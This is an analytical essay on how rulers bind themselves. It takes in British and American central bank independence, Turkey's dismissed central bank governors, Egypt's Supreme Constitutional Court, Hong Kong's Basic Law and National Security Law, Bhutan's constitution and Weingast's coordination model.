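On 6 May 1997, days after Labour won a general election, Britain's new Chancellor of the Exchequer, Gordon Brown, announced that the Bank of England would set interest rates. Until then, Chancellors had set them after meeting the Bank's Governor. The previous government had refused to hand over the decision but had begun publishing the minutes of those meetings. According to the San Francisco Fed's *The Old Lady of Threadneedle Street Gets Her Independence*, publishing them strengthened the Governor's position because the public could see when he and the Chancellor disagreed.

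### What Britain handed over, and what it kept

Brown gave control of interest rates to a nine-member Monetary Policy Committee, which would decide by majority vote and publish its minutes. The government still chose the inflation target and the Bank decided how to meet it, an arrangement economists call instrument independence. Two weeks later Brown told the Commons that the government could also override the Bank in "extreme circumstances". Spiegel, in *Central Bank Independence and Inflation Expectations*, thought the phrase vague enough to let ministers step in whenever they disagreed with the Bank, which is when independence matters most. Parliament narrowed the power in 1998. The Treasury must lay any override order before Parliament, and the order lapses after 28 days unless both houses approve it. No government used the power in its first quarter-century.

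Spiegel, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, used bond prices to measure how far investors believed the announcement. A conventional British government bond, or gilt, pays fixed sums, while an index-linked gilt pays sums that rise with retail prices. Investors who expect more inflation therefore demand a higher yield on the conventional gilt only. If *R* is the conventional yield and *r* the index-linked one, both paid half-yearly, expected inflation πᵉ satisfies

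(1 + *R*/2)² = (1 + πᵉ) × (1 + *r*/2)²

Yields of 7.5 and 3.6 per cent, for example, imply expected inflation of about 3.9 per cent a year. Spiegel made this calculation each day for three pairs of gilts.

| Gilts maturing in | 28 April | 2 May | 6 May (announcement) | 13 May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 3.75% | 3.60% | 3.45% | 3.36% |
| 2006 | 3.97% | 3.80% | 3.57% | 3.42% |
| 2016 | 4.01% | 3.85% | 3.51% | 3.41% |

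Expected inflation implied by the longest gilts fell by 0.34 percentage points on the day of the announcement, ten times the standard deviation of its movements over the previous 120 days. It fell less for short gilts, as it should if investors expected the new arrangement to last.

Brown also raised interest rates by a quarter of a point in the same speech, but forecasters had expected at least that much. The election result moved expected inflation by only about 0.01 points. Spiegel reports a further figure, a fall of 0.60 points over the two weeks around the announcement, but this is weaker evidence because about a quarter of the fall came before 2 May. Labour's manifesto had promised to free the Bank from political manipulation, so investors may have anticipated the reform, but gilt prices can't show whether they did. Some of the fall may also reflect investors wanting less compensation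 for inflation risk, which Spiegel's method counts as expected inflation.

Chadha, Macmillan and Nolan, in *Independence Day for the "Old Lady"*, found that medium- and long-term interest rates fell by about 0.5 percentage points. They show the fall is consistent with policymakers becoming much more averse to missing the inflation target, as if Britain had appointed the stern central banker Rogoff proposed.

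The government gained from this for much the same reason as the king who accepted a council. If it had meant to keep inflation low all along, it had been paying lenders extra interest to cover inflation it did not intend to cause. On £10 billion of long-term borrowing, an interest rate half a percentage point lower saves £50 million a year.

A later Parliament could still repeal the Bank of England's independence, and investors did not trust it completely. A week after the announcement, they still expected inflation of about 3.4 per cent over the life of the longest gilts, above the government's target of 2.5 per cent.

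### Does independence cause low inflation?

The economists Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers published the best-known comparison across countries in 1993. They ranked sixteen rich countries by the independence of their central banks and compared the ranking with average inflation between 1955 and 1988. Germany and Switzerland, with the most independent banks, had inflation of about 3 per cent a year. Spain and New Zealand, both ranked near the bottom, had 8.5 and 7.6 per cent. Independence made no visible difference to growth or unemployment. That fits Barro and Gordon's model, in which inflation that people expect creates no jobs. It fits Rogoff's model less well, because in that model a stern central banker lets employment vary more.

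Sixteen countries is a small sample, and the ranking depended heavily on reading statutes. The Congressional Research Service notes that the literature has no consistent definition of independence. Spiegel points out that an index built from laws misses informal arrangements and the personalities of the people in charge. Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti had already run into this problem in 1992, when they compared up to 72 countries. Legal independence predicted inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones, where the better predictor was how often the central bank governor was replaced.

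Adam Posen raised a deeper objection in 1995. He argued that banks and other lenders lose from inflation, and where they are politically strong they press for both an independent central bank and stable prices. Independence and low inflation would then appear together even if independence did not lower inflation. Germans who remembered the hyperinflation of 1923 might have insisted on stable prices even without an independent central bank. The rule of law could have a similar effect, since a government that generally obeys the law may also collect its taxes and have less need to print money. Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron found in 1997 that independence explained little about inflation once they allowed for other differences between countries, such as openness to trade.

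Evidence from later, larger data sets favours independence but does not settle the question. Ana Carolina Garriga and Cesar Rodriguez studied 118 developing countries between 1980 and 2013 and found lower inflation where the law gave the central bank more independence. The effect was stronger in more democratic countries, as one would expect if legal limits work mainly where people can safely object to breaches.

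Spiegel's evidence addresses Posen's argument more directly, because British attitudes to inflation can't have changed much in a single day. But it shows only what inflation investors expected, not what followed. Those investors were also judging a promise made in a country whose governments usually obey their own laws.

### Turkey dismisses its governors

Turkey gave its central bank legal independence in 2001, during a financial crisis, and inflation fell from over 50 per cent to below 10 by 2004. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who maintains that high interest rates cause inflation, took direct control of appointments by decree in 2018. In July 2019 he dismissed the governor, Murat Çetinkaya, who had kept the bank's main rate at 24 per cent. He dismissed the next governor in November 2020. He removed that governor's successor, Naci Ağbal, after four months, in March 2021, two days after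 Ağbal raised the rate to 19 per cent. The lira fell by as much as 15 per cent when trading resumed.

Ağbal's successor cut the rate to 14 per cent by the end of 2021, although inflation was already rising. In October 2022 Turkey's official inflation rate passed 85 per cent. Russia's invasion of Ukraine raised energy prices everywhere that year, but inflation in the euro area, which bought much of the same fuel, peaked at just under 11 per cent.

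No court reinstated any of the three governors. Currency traders sold the lira in response to Erdoğan's decisions, but most of the cost fell on people who earned and saved in lira, and he won re-election in May 2023. He then appointed officials who raised the interest rate from 8.5 to 50 per cent within a year. The losses may eventually have changed his mind, but they could not stop him while he was willing to let other people bear them.

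### Presidents and the Federal Reserve

The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, has seven governors, who serve staggered fourteen-year terms. The president may remove one only "for cause". For 111 years no president tried to, but several pressured the Fed in other ways.

The economist Thomas Drechsel used archives to count personal contacts between presidents and Fed officials from 1933 to 2016. Most contacts are innocent, so to estimate the effect of political pressure he used the early 1970s, when Richard Nixon is known to have pressed the Fed's chairman, Arthur Burns, for easier money before an election. He estimated that half as much pressure as Nixon applied, sustained for six months, raises prices by about 8 per cent in the long run and has no lasting effect on output. The estimate relies on one unusual president, and any statistical model will struggle to separate the effects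 of his pressure from those of the 1970s oil shocks.

Donald Trump criticised the Fed on Twitter during his first term. Francesco Bianchi, Thilo Kind and Howard Kung studied the price of contracts that pay according to the Fed's future interest rate, in a short window around each tweet, when little else was likely to move it. The expected rate fell a little on average, and the falls added up to about 0.1 percentage points, less than half of the smallest change the Fed normally makes. Traders apparently thought the Fed would give way slightly.

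In his second term Trump went further, and people outside the Fed had to decide whether to stop him.

### The inquiry into Jerome Powell

In January 2026 the Fed's chairman, Jerome Powell, disclosed that prosecutors had served the Fed with grand-jury subpoenas in an investigation of his Senate testimony about the cost of renovating its headquarters. In March a federal judge, James Boasberg, quashed the subpoenas as a pretext for pressing Powell to vote for lower interest rates or resign, according to CBS News' *Justice Department drops probe into Fed Chair Jerome Powell*. Boasberg later refused to reconsider. Prosecutors then made an unannounced visit to the building site, and the Fed denied them entry.

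Boasberg had taken away the prosecutors' main tool, but they could have appealed. The inquiry ended because the president wanted the Senate to confirm Kevin Warsh, his nominee to succeed Powell as chairman, whose term was due to end in May. Thom Tillis, a Republican senator, announced that he would vote for no Fed nominee until the inquiry closed. Republicans held the Senate Banking Committee by 13 seats to 11, so his vote could deadlock it, and the president had little to threaten him with because he had decided not to run again. In April Jeanine Pirro, the chief prosecutor in Washington, said the investigation was continuing. Two days later she closed it and left the matter to the Fed's inspector general.

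William III accepted limits in the 1690s because he needed money from Parliament. Trump needed a vote, and once he had it, his chosen chairman took over the Fed. Tillis could not make the settlement permanent, and Pirro reserved the right to reopen the investigation of Powell. In October, Attorney General Todd Blanche said his department was not reopening it (Brown 2026, *DOJ says it won't reopen probe into Fed's Powell*).

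### Lisa Cook's seat

The attempt to remove Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, began earlier. On 20 August 2025 the head of the housing finance agency published a letter accusing her of mortgage fraud. It claimed that in 2021, before she joined the Fed, she had declared two homes at once as her principal residence. Cook denies the accusation. Within half an hour of the letter's publication Trump called on her to resign, and five days later he announced that he had fired her. Her term was to run until 2038.

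Cook sued. On 9 September a district judge ordered that she stay in office while the case continued, and six days later an appeals court let the order stand. The order could be carried out without force because the Fed only had to keep counting her votes, which it did.

The government asked the Supreme Court to lift the order. In the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), decided on 29 June, five justices refused. Chief Justice Roberts's opinion rejected three arguments, any one of which would have let a president dismiss governors more or less as he pleased:

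- that no court could review whether the president had cause
- that almost any concern about a governor's conduct or integrity would count as cause
- that judges could award a dismissed governor back pay but could not keep her in post during the lawsuit

The opinion also explains why the threat of removal matters even if a president seldom carries it out. If any alleged misstep could serve as a pretext, a governor would have that in mind when she voted.

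Roberts presents the Federal Reserve as an old case of self-binding. During the Revolutionary War the Continental Congress printed so much money that its currency became nearly worthless. It realised that it would have to "tie its own hands" by placing the power to create money elsewhere, which led to the Bank of North America. Congress let the charter of a successor, the First Bank of the United States, expire in 1811, and in 1832 President Andrew Jackson vetoed a bill to extend the Second Bank's charter. Both banks needed a new law to survive, so their opponents only had to block it. The Federal Reserve has needed no renewal since 1927, and a president who wants to end its independence must persuade Congress or find a way to replace the people who run it.

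The ruling protects those people less firmly than Roberts's language suggests. The Court did not decide whether Cook had committed fraud or whether fraud before taking office would be cause for removal. It ruled on the narrow ground that Trump had given her no notice of the evidence and no proper chance to answer. The government had argued that his social media post telling her to resign was enough notice. The Court said in a footnote that he may try again. Axios' *2 Supreme Court rulings treat the Fed as an exception* (2026) concluded that a president who establishes cause more carefully could still dismiss a governor.

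On the same day, the Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, which concerned a member of the Federal Trade Commission. It voted 6 to 3 to overrule a 1935 precedent, *Humphrey's Executor*, and ended protection from removal at other independent agencies (Paul Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence*). The Fed is now an exception to the general rule, based on the history of the early national banks. When the Court first hinted at this exception in 2025, Justice Elena Kagan called it a puzzle, because she thought the Fed's independence had the same legal basis as that of the other agencies (Axios' *What the Supreme Court has said about Trump's ability to fire Fed officials* (2025)). Justice Barrett, who dissented in *Cook*, also saw a serious tension between the two rulings.

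One changed vote would have let Trump remove Cook at once. The constitutional protection has somewhat more support than that, because only one of the four dissenters, Justice Thomas, argued that it was invalid. The other three mainly objected that the majority had decided too much too early.

### A second attempt

In October 2026 Trump set up a committee to investigate Cook and ordered her to attend a hearing on 5 November, according to PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (2026). He called it a committee of inquiry, a phrase Roberts had used in passing for a panel that President Taft convened before dismissing two officials. Roberts gave that panel as an example of more process than the law required. The White House intended Trump's committee to provide the notice and hearing that Cook had not received in 2025.

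Its three members are Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser; Andrea Lucas, whom he appointed to head the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission; and Keith Sonderling, his choice for Labor Secretary. They are to report findings and recommend whether there is cause to remove Cook. The White House moved the closed hearing to 14 December (Ballard Spahr's *Trump Committee To Hold Hearing On Possible Removal Of Lisa D. Cook* (2026)). On 17 November Cook's lawyers replied that she would not attend, saying the panel was a façade for a decision already made. Officials had warned her that the committee might hold her absence against her (the Los Angeles Times' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026)).

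If Trump dismisses her again, judges will have to decide whether the charge shows that she is unfit for the post or only that he wants a more congenial governor. They can do so because he can't dismiss them, a protection similar to the one English judges gained under the Act of 1701. Congress could also step in, but it had not needed to while the courts were restraining him, and his party held a majority there.

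Markets have played a part in this, mostly because people feared how they would react. The Supreme Court normally publishes opinions one at a time, but it released *Slaughter* and *Cook* together. Thomas Berry of the Cato Institute, quoted in Courthouse News' *With Fed independence on the line, Supreme Court left no room for questions*, thought Roberts may have worried about how investors would react if only *Slaughter* were public for half an hour. Justice Kavanaugh, whose vote was decisive, as was every other vote in the majority, wrote that he would not risk destabilising the economy by leaving the Fed's status open.

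Bond prices are harder to interpret. They moved little when Trump announced Cook's dismissal, perhaps because investors did not care or because they expected judges to block it. Long-term American yields were higher in late 2026, but war and energy prices had also pushed them up, and a rise spread over months can't show how much came from pressure on the Fed. Spiegel could link the fall in expected inflation to Brown's speech because the fall happened within a day and because index-linked gilts let him separate expected inflation from the rest of the yield.

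### The case against independence

Jackson's veto message gave an early version of the critics' argument. He opposed using government "to make the rich richer and the potent more powerful" at the expense of farmers, mechanics and labourers. Interest rates still move money between lenders and borrowers, and a rise that brings down inflation can put people out of work. Critics ask why unelected officials should make those choices, and why voters can't change the policy by changing the government. Justice Thomas made a constitutional version of the argument in *Cook*, saying that the president must be able to dismiss those who exercise executive power on his behalf.

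Critics who don't want more inflation can also point to the record of independent central banks. In 2022 inflation passed 9 per cent in the United States and 11 per cent in Britain, after both countries' independent central banks had been slow to raise rates. Scott Bessent, Trump's Treasury Secretary, has argued that the Fed's large bond purchases enriched people who already owned assets and took it well beyond its proper job.

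The record of 2022 gives people reason to distrust central bankers' forecasts, but little reason to let a president choose interest rates. The Bank of England and the Fed went on to raise rates sharply, which elected leaders seldom want to do, and inflation fell. Turkey's government controlled its rates that year, and inflation there was much higher. The complaint about bond purchases is stronger, because buying assets on a huge scale resembles the spending decisions that elected bodies normally make. Roberts left room for a similar complaint in a footnote, where he warned that the Court was not approving Fed powers only weakly connected to monetary policy.

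The British arrangement partly meets the democratic objection, because elected ministers choose the target and can override the Bank if they do so openly. In the United States, Congress likewise sets the Federal Reserve's goals and protects its governors from removal. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) notes that Congress could define the causes for removal, specify what kind of hearing a governor should have, or abolish the protection.

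## Rulers without a domestic rival: Egypt's court, Hong Kong's autonomy and Bhutan's constitution

Lisa Cook has kept her seat at the Federal Reserve so far because the president can't dismiss the judges who protect her. By contrast, Egypt's presidents, the Chinese Communist Party and the kings of Bhutan had no rival at home strong enough to hold them to a promise, yet each accepted a limit on its power.

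### Guarantees that investors ignored

The army officers who seized power in Egypt in 1952, led by Gamal Abdel Nasser, took over the private sector in the early 1960s, except for small workshops and shops. In 1969 Nasser dismissed more than 200 judges and other judicial officials by decree. The political scientist Tamir Moustafa, in *The Struggle for Constitutional Power* (2007), estimates that Egyptians sent about $2 billion a year abroad, some three and a half times what domestic sources invested at home.

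Nasser's successor, Anwar Sadat, needed that money back. In 1971 he issued a law against seizing private property without a legal order, and a new constitution that promised to protect private property. Officials announced that 99.98 per cent of voters had approved the constitution, a figure unlikely to reassure anyone who doubted that the government would accept unfavourable results. The constitution also allowed seizures "in the cases specified in the law", and the government wrote the laws. A further law in 1974 offered foreign companies tax exemptions and repeated the guarantee.

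Few companies took up the offer. Moustafa's earlier article, *Law versus the State* (2003), puts foreign direct investment between 1971 and 1980 at only $442 million. 81 per cent of the capital allocated to projects under the scheme went into fields such as services and tourism, where a company could recover its money quickly and would lose little if the state took over. Nearly every American firm that came bought insurance from a United States government agency, and the cost cut substantially into profits. The insurance covered expropriation, war and currency restrictions, so we can't tell from it how much each risk worried investors, but the firms were clearly unwilling to rely on Sadat's word.

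### A court that chose its own members

In 1979 Sadat created the Supreme Constitutional Court and gave it the power to strike down laws. Mustafa Khalil, then prime minister, told Moustafa that Sadat wanted to reassure investors because the ruling party's majority could reverse any earlier law. Mahmoud Fahmy, who helped draft the court's law, recalled that foreign investors and embassies had asked what protections they would have. Both men were speaking about twenty years later. Moustafa adds that Sadat also wanted to distance himself from Nasser by presenting Egypt as a state ruled by law.

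Earlier drafts would have made the court much weaker. Most gave the justices renewable terms of five to seven years, and one made their rulings advisory. Under the final law nobody could remove a justice before retirement age, and only the other justices could discipline him. The president appointed new justices from two nominations, one by the chief justice and one by the justices together. In practice both nominations always named the same person, so the court chose its own members. It also controlled its own budget. Elsewhere, ministries rewarded cooperative judges with paid consulting work, but the court's justices could not accept such work.

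The president kept the right to appoint anyone who met the minimum qualifications as chief justice, but for two decades he always chose the most senior justice.

The justices gave investors what Sadat had promised. Thousands of people received compensation for property the state had seized, and the justices struck down limits on how much they could claim. They also ruled the election laws unconstitutional in 1987 and 1990, forcing the government each time to dissolve parliament and hold early elections. By 1995, judges, mostly in the administrative courts, had legalized ten of Egypt's thirteen opposition parties.

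The government put up with this partly because it found the court useful. Nasser had frozen rents and let families inherit leases, so a good apartment in central Cairo could cost three dollars a month. Landlords stopped building and maintaining homes, but ministers were afraid to raise the rents of millions of tenants. In 1997 the justices struck down the provision that froze commercial rents, which affected more than 800,000 tenants. The government then passed a law raising rents gradually, and it could say it was only obeying the court.

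The justices also avoided the matters the government cared about most. In 1984 they upheld the emergency courts in which it tried its opponents, and then dismissed dozens of further challenges. A case about trying civilians in military courts reached them in 1995, and years later they still had not ruled on it. Moustafa calls this "bounded activism", and thinks the president tolerated the court because he could have his opponents tried in other courts. But the justices had some leverage. According to sources Moustafa considers credible, they informally warned the government that they would rule against it in pending cases if it attacked their independence.

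### Taking the court back

By the late 1990s the court had become less useful to the government and more of a financial threat. Economic reform had slowed, so Hosni Mubarak, president since 1981, had less need for rulings that advanced it. Meanwhile, 92 petitions challenged the sales tax, and the justice minister estimated that defeat could cost the state 7.7 billion Egyptian pounds ($2.3 billion). In July 1998 Mubarak decreed that when the court struck down a tax, only people who already had a case before it could claim their money back.

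In June 2000 the justices struck down a law that restricted private associations. The ruling protected the human rights groups that had been bringing many of the cases. In July they ruled that members of the judiciary had to supervise every polling station. Voting inside the polling stations that autumn was the cleanest yet, but police blocked some of the roads leading to them. Independents linked to the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement, won 17 seats despite mass arrests of its members.

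The chief justice retired in late 2001. Mubarak replaced him with Fathi Nagib, formerly the second most powerful official in the justice ministry, who had drafted much of the legislation before the court, including the associations law. Nagib immediately brought in five more justices, which enlarged the court by half. Both steps were legal, because the 1979 law did not fix the number of justices or require the president to promote the most senior one. Nagib told Moustafa that the justices had been issuing "rulings that were bombs" to please the opposition, and that Mubarak could now count on rulings in the country's interest. An activist challenged Nagib's appointment, and an administrative court found enough merit to refer the case to the constitutional court, which Nagib now led.

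Lawyers, opposition parties and human rights groups had defended the court loudly in 1998, but by 2001 the government had weakened all of them. It had suspended the lawyers' association in 1996 and restricted the foreign funding that human rights groups depended on. It had also prosecuted Saad Eddin Ibrahim, a sociologist who organised election monitors, and an emergency court had sentenced him to seven years in prison. Foreign investors might have been able to protest more effectively. But they had asked for safe property, and Mubarak was not seizing factories, so they probably had little reason to object to a more obedient court as long as it continued to protect them.

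The ruling on polling stations relied on an article of the constitution that put elections under judicial supervision. In 2007 the government amended that article and ended the requirement for a judge at every ballot box.

### Fifty years of autonomy for Hong Kong

Britain's lease on most of Hong Kong was due to expire in 1997, and China wanted the whole territory back. The negotiations made investors nervous, and in September 1983 the Hong Kong dollar fell so sharply that the colonial government pegged it to the American dollar the next month. Much of China's trade and foreign investment passed through Hong Kong, so Beijing did not want to take over a city that people and capital had left. Beijing also hoped that a generous arrangement would persuade Taiwan to accept a similar one.

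In the Joint Declaration of December 1984, China promised Hong Kong a high degree of autonomy for fifty years from 1997, except in defence and foreign affairs. The territory would keep its capitalist economy and its freedoms of speech, press and association, and its courts would have the final say in its own cases. The treaty provided no tribunal to settle disputes, and Britain could not have sent an army to enforce it.

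China wrote these promises into the Basic Law, which its parliament, the National People's Congress, adopted in 1990. Under Article 2 of the *Basic Law of the Hong Kong Special Administrative Region*, the autonomy is delegated, because the Congress "authorizes" Hong Kong to govern itself. The crucial clause, Article 158, reproduced in the University of Hong Kong's *Textual History* of the law, gives the power to interpret the Basic Law to the Standing Committee of the Congress, a body that the Communist Party controls.

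Hong Kong's courts may interpret the law when they decide cases. But before giving a final judgment that depends on a clause about Beijing's responsibilities or its relations with the territory, they must ask the Standing Committee what the clause means. They must follow any interpretation the committee issues, although it does not affect judgments they have already given. Before the handover, critics asked how this fit with the promise that final judgments would be made in Hong Kong. In the example of the king's loan, the council could withhold the king's revenue after a default, but the king would decide what counted as a default.

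The Standing Committee first used the power in 1999. Hong Kong's highest court had ruled that many mainland-born children of residents had a right to live there. The Hong Kong government feared that a very large number of people would come and asked the committee for an interpretation, which was much narrower than the court's. In 2004 the committee issued an interpretation without a request, which China Daily's *Basic Law of the Hong Kong Special Administrative Region* (2016) reprints. It concerned the annexes on how Hong Kong chose its leader, the chief executive, and its legislature, and it barred the territory from beginning to change either method until the committee agreed that a change was needed. Six elected legislators lost their seats after a 2016 interpretation about oaths of office.

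*Basic Laws of Hong Kong and Macau* (2019), a law journal article, argues that the committee had in effect illegally amended the Basic Law by interpreting it. It proposes that the committee treat the law as a limit on its own interpretations. That would work if the committee wanted to be limited, but nobody could make it comply.

The promise still had considerable force for two decades. Newspapers criticized Beijing, and crowds gathered every June to mourn the protesters the army killed around Tiananmen Square in 1989. In 2003 about half a million people marched against a security bill that the Basic Law required Hong Kong to pass. A pro-business party then withdrew its support, and the government dropped the bill.

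During these years Hong Kong's economic importance to China fell. By the World Bank's figures, its output was equal to about 18 per cent of the mainland's in 1997, 10 per cent in 2003, under 4 per cent in 2010 and a little over 2 per cent in 2020. Over the whole period Hong Kong's economy roughly doubled in dollar terms, while the mainland's grew about fifteenfold. Beijing therefore had less to lose by breaking its promise. But most of the fall had happened by 2010, so it can't explain why Beijing waited until 2020. The protests of 2019 explain the timing better. They began over a bill that would have allowed extradition to the mainland, lasted for months and became violent. In November of that year, opposition candidates won control of 17 of the 18 district councils.

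### The National Security Law

On 30 June 2020 the Standing Committee passed a National Security Law for Hong Kong. It added the law to an annex of the Basic Law that lists the mainland laws in force in the territory, so Hong Kong's legislature never voted on it. Residents could not read the text until it took effect at 11 p.m. that day.

The law sets a maximum sentence of life imprisonment for secession, subversion, terrorism and collusion with foreign forces, and it overrides conflicting local laws. The chief executive decides which judges may hear these cases. Defendants seldom get bail, and mainland courts can take over certain cases. Hong Kong's courts have no jurisdiction over the security office Beijing set up in the city.

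The Standing Committee can interpret this law too. In 2022 Hong Kong's highest court allowed Jimmy Lai, the publisher of an opposition newspaper, to hire a British barrister for his trial. The committee then issued an interpretation requiring courts to obtain the chief executive's ruling before admitting foreign lawyers to such cases, and Lai did not get his barrister.

In 2021 prosecutors charged 47 opposition politicians and activists with conspiracy to commit subversion for holding an unofficial primary to choose candidates for the legislature. The courts convicted 45 of them. Also in 2021, Beijing cut the number of publicly elected legislators from 35 out of 70 to 20 out of 90. Police now check all candidates before a committee vets them, and no court can review the committee's decisions. According to the UK Foreign Office's *Six-monthly report on Hong Kong* (2026), no pro-democracy candidate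 stood in the elections of 2021 or 2025, and the authorities made 69 more national security arrests in 2025. On 14 December 2025 the Democratic Party, the largest opposition party, voted to disband. The next day a court convicted Lai of colluding with foreign forces and publishing seditious material, and later sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

Hong Kong's institutions still differ from the mainland's. In September 2025 a jury acquitted seven defendants of conspiracy under an older anti-terrorism law. The same month the legislature rejected a government bill to register same-sex partnerships, although the highest court had ruled in 2023 that the lack of legal recognition was unconstitutional. It was the government's first such defeat since the electoral changes.

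The economic side of the promise has lasted best. According to Hong Kong Watch's *UK Foreign Office publishes latest six-monthly report on Hong Kong* (2025), the British government concluded in October 2025 that the territory still had "a high degree of autonomy" in economic, monetary and financial matters. Hong Kong has its own currency and customs territory, and its courts still decide commercial disputes under English-style law. The mainland profits from this system, and investors can leave if Beijing undermines it. As in Egypt, the ruler kept the commitments that mattered most to investors and withdrew those that helped its opponents.

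### Did China keep its word?

Britain regards the Joint Declaration as a binding treaty that runs until 2047, and says China has breached it. The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard reported that David Cameron, then foreign secretary, called the National Security Law a breach in 2024. According to the Foreign Office, China had said the law would affect only a "handful" of criminals.

In *Embassy Spokesperson on the UK's Six-monthly Report on Hong Kong* (2026), the Chinese Embassy in London says that the Joint Declaration was essentially about China resuming sovereignty and gives Britain no right to interfere. Hong Kong's government maintains that it has successfully implemented the arrangement officially called "one country, two systems". It has told Britain to stop "distorting the truth" about Lai's trial, according to The Star's *Hong Kong condemns UK 'smears' as interference in latest city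 monitoring report* (2025). Chinese officials also argue that every state treats national security as a matter for the central government, and that the law ended months of violence.

The Basic Law partly supports China, because it lets the Standing Committee interpret its clauses and add mainland laws to the annex. But it restricts those additions to defence, foreign affairs and other matters outside Hong Kong's autonomy, and it requires the territory to pass security laws "on its own". Imprisoning people for organising a primary also seems incompatible with respecting freedom of speech and association. Britain has the better case on what China promised, though the Standing Committee decides what the Basic Law means and no court has jurisdiction over the treaty dispute.

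Other countries could only impose consequences for the breach. The United States ended most of Hong Kong's special trade treatment in 2020 and imposed sanctions on officials, and Britain offered many residents a route to citizenship, but Beijing did not change course.

### The king who asked for limits

Jigme Singye Wangchuck became the fourth king of Bhutan in 1972 and ruled a country that had no political parties. In 1998 he handed most executive business to a council of ministers and persuaded the National Assembly to accept the power to remove a king by a two-thirds vote. The Assembly had held a similar power under his father but gave it up soon after his father died.

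In 2001 the king ordered a constitution to be drafted. A committee of 39 released its draft in March 2005, and the king and the crown prince discussed it at public meetings around the country, where many people asked the king to keep his powers. He abdicated in favour of his son in December 2006, aged 51. Bhutan's first elected parliament debated the draft article by article for three weeks and adopted it in July 2008. Dorji, in *The Progressive Monarchy of Bhutan*, traces a more gradual process of constitutional change back to the seventeenth century, when a Buddhist leader from Tibet unified the country.

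The old king argued that a country should not depend on one man who ruled by birth. Himal Southasian's *A constitutional order in Thimpu* made a similar point about the draft constitution, which would replace the "benevolence of its ruler" with the rule of law. The king may also have been protecting his dynasty, since a king who gives up power while he is popular can negotiate much better terms than one who is forced out. In neighbouring Nepal, an uprising stripped the king of his powers in 2006, and the monarchy ended two years later.

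Article 2 of the constitution sets out how Bhutan can remove its king. He must abdicate if he wilfully violates the constitution or becomes permanently mentally disabled, and the procedure has several steps:

- Two-thirds of the members of parliament must submit a motion. Parliament has 72 members, so this takes 48.
- The chief justice presides over a joint sitting of both houses, where the king may answer the charge in person, in writing or through a representative.
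- Three-quarters of the members, or 54, must vote for the motion.
- A majority of voters must approve it in a national referendum.

A king who loses the referendum gives way to his heir, so the procedure can remove a king but not the monarchy. Every king must also step down at 65 if his heir has come of age. Article 2 is entrenched (harder to change than an ordinary law) because parliament can amend it only through a referendum. Parliament set the rules for holding referendums in the 2008 *National Referendum Act of the Kingdom of Bhutan*.

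The enforcers would be members of parliament, the chief justice and the voters. The king has some influence over parliament and the chief justice, since he names five members of the upper house and appoints the chief justice after consulting a judicial commission. Nobody can take him to court, and he is supreme commander of the armed forces. Some of the people with most reason to oppose the monarchy have no vote. In the early 1990s, under the fourth king, about 100,000 Nepali-speaking people fled Bhutan or left under government pressure, and ended up in refugee camps in Nepal.

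Other parts of the constitution have worked. The governing party has lost every general election since the first in 2008 and has handed over power each time. In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled that the government had violated the constitution by raising vehicle taxes without parliament's approval.

No one has tried to use the removal clause, so it is unclear whether it would work. It may have gone unused because the kings feared it, just as the king in the loan example never pays the penalty for default. But a clause that would fail on the first attempt could also go unused for decades if the kings behaved well. The fourth king's generosity is weak evidence of how a worse king would act, because someone who volunteers to limit his power is the least likely to abuse it. The retirement rule should provide some evidence sooner, when the present king turns 65 in February 2045. His elder son will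 then be 29.

### Who controls the limit

| | Egypt's court | Hong Kong's autonomy | Bhutan's constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the last word on what the limit means | The justices | The Standing Committee in Beijing | The Supreme Court |
| The ruler's influence over those who apply it | The president could appoint any qualified person as chief justice | Beijing appoints the chief executive, who selects the judges for security cases | The king appoints the chief justice after consulting a commission |
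| Who could make a breach costly | Foreign investors, if it threatened their property | Investors, and foreign governments through sanctions | Parliament and the voters |
| What happened | The president took control after 22 years | Beijing overrode much of it after 23 years | No king has challenged it |

Egypt's justices had the final say on the law for as long as they chose their own colleagues. Mubarak could change this by using the one appointment that the 1979 law had left to him, so he did not have to abolish the court or ignore its rulings. Beijing could leave most of Hong Kong's judges in place because it could decide what the Basic Law meant. Both rulers also came to need the arrangement less, Mubarak because reform had slowed and Beijing because the mainland had grown rich. If the ruler who sets a limit can interpret it, appoint the judges who enforce it or stop needing it, the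 limit lasts only as long as that ruler wants it.

Whether a ruler wants to keep a limit on its own power depends on what it would lose by ending it. Egypt's government twice dissolved a parliament it controlled, and Hong Kong's government dropped its security bill after the march of 2003, though neither wanted to. The promises in both places eventually failed, but before then some Egyptians recovered the value of seized property and Hong Kong journalists published freely for two decades. Opponents lost that protection when they became a serious threat, which is when they most needed it.

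Bhutan's king has less control over the limits on his power than Mubarak or Beijing had, since he can't rewrite Article 2 without winning a referendum. But those limits work only if he leaves when voters tell him to. If he refused, the outcome would depend on whether the army obeyed him, as its supreme commander, or the result of the vote.

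## What the credible cases have in common

If a king of Bhutan lost the referendum and refused to step down, no higher authority could remove him. Soldiers, ministers and members of parliament would each have to decide whether to obey him, and each would want to know what the others would do. People under any supreme ruler face the same problem, and several scholars have modelled how they might still hold him to a limit.

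### Two groups and one ruler

Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats policing a ruler as a coordination problem among citizens. In the model, the ruler depends on two groups. He falls if both oppose him but can survive if only one does, and he can choose which group to wrong.

A made-up example shows the difficulty. Each group has 8 and the ruler has 2 as long as he respects both groups' property. If he robs a group, it loses 6 and he gains 3, because the seizure destroys the other 3. A group that resists gives up 1. If both resist, the victim keeps its property and the ruler loses his office.

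| What happens | Group A | Group B | Ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler respects both groups | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Ruler robs A, nobody resists | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Ruler robs A, only A resists | 1 | 8 | 5 |
| Ruler robs A, only B resists | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| Ruler robs A, both resist | 7 | 7 | 0 |

B is better off by 1 if it stays out, whatever A does. A knows this, and resisting alone would only add to its losses. So the ruler robs A unopposed.

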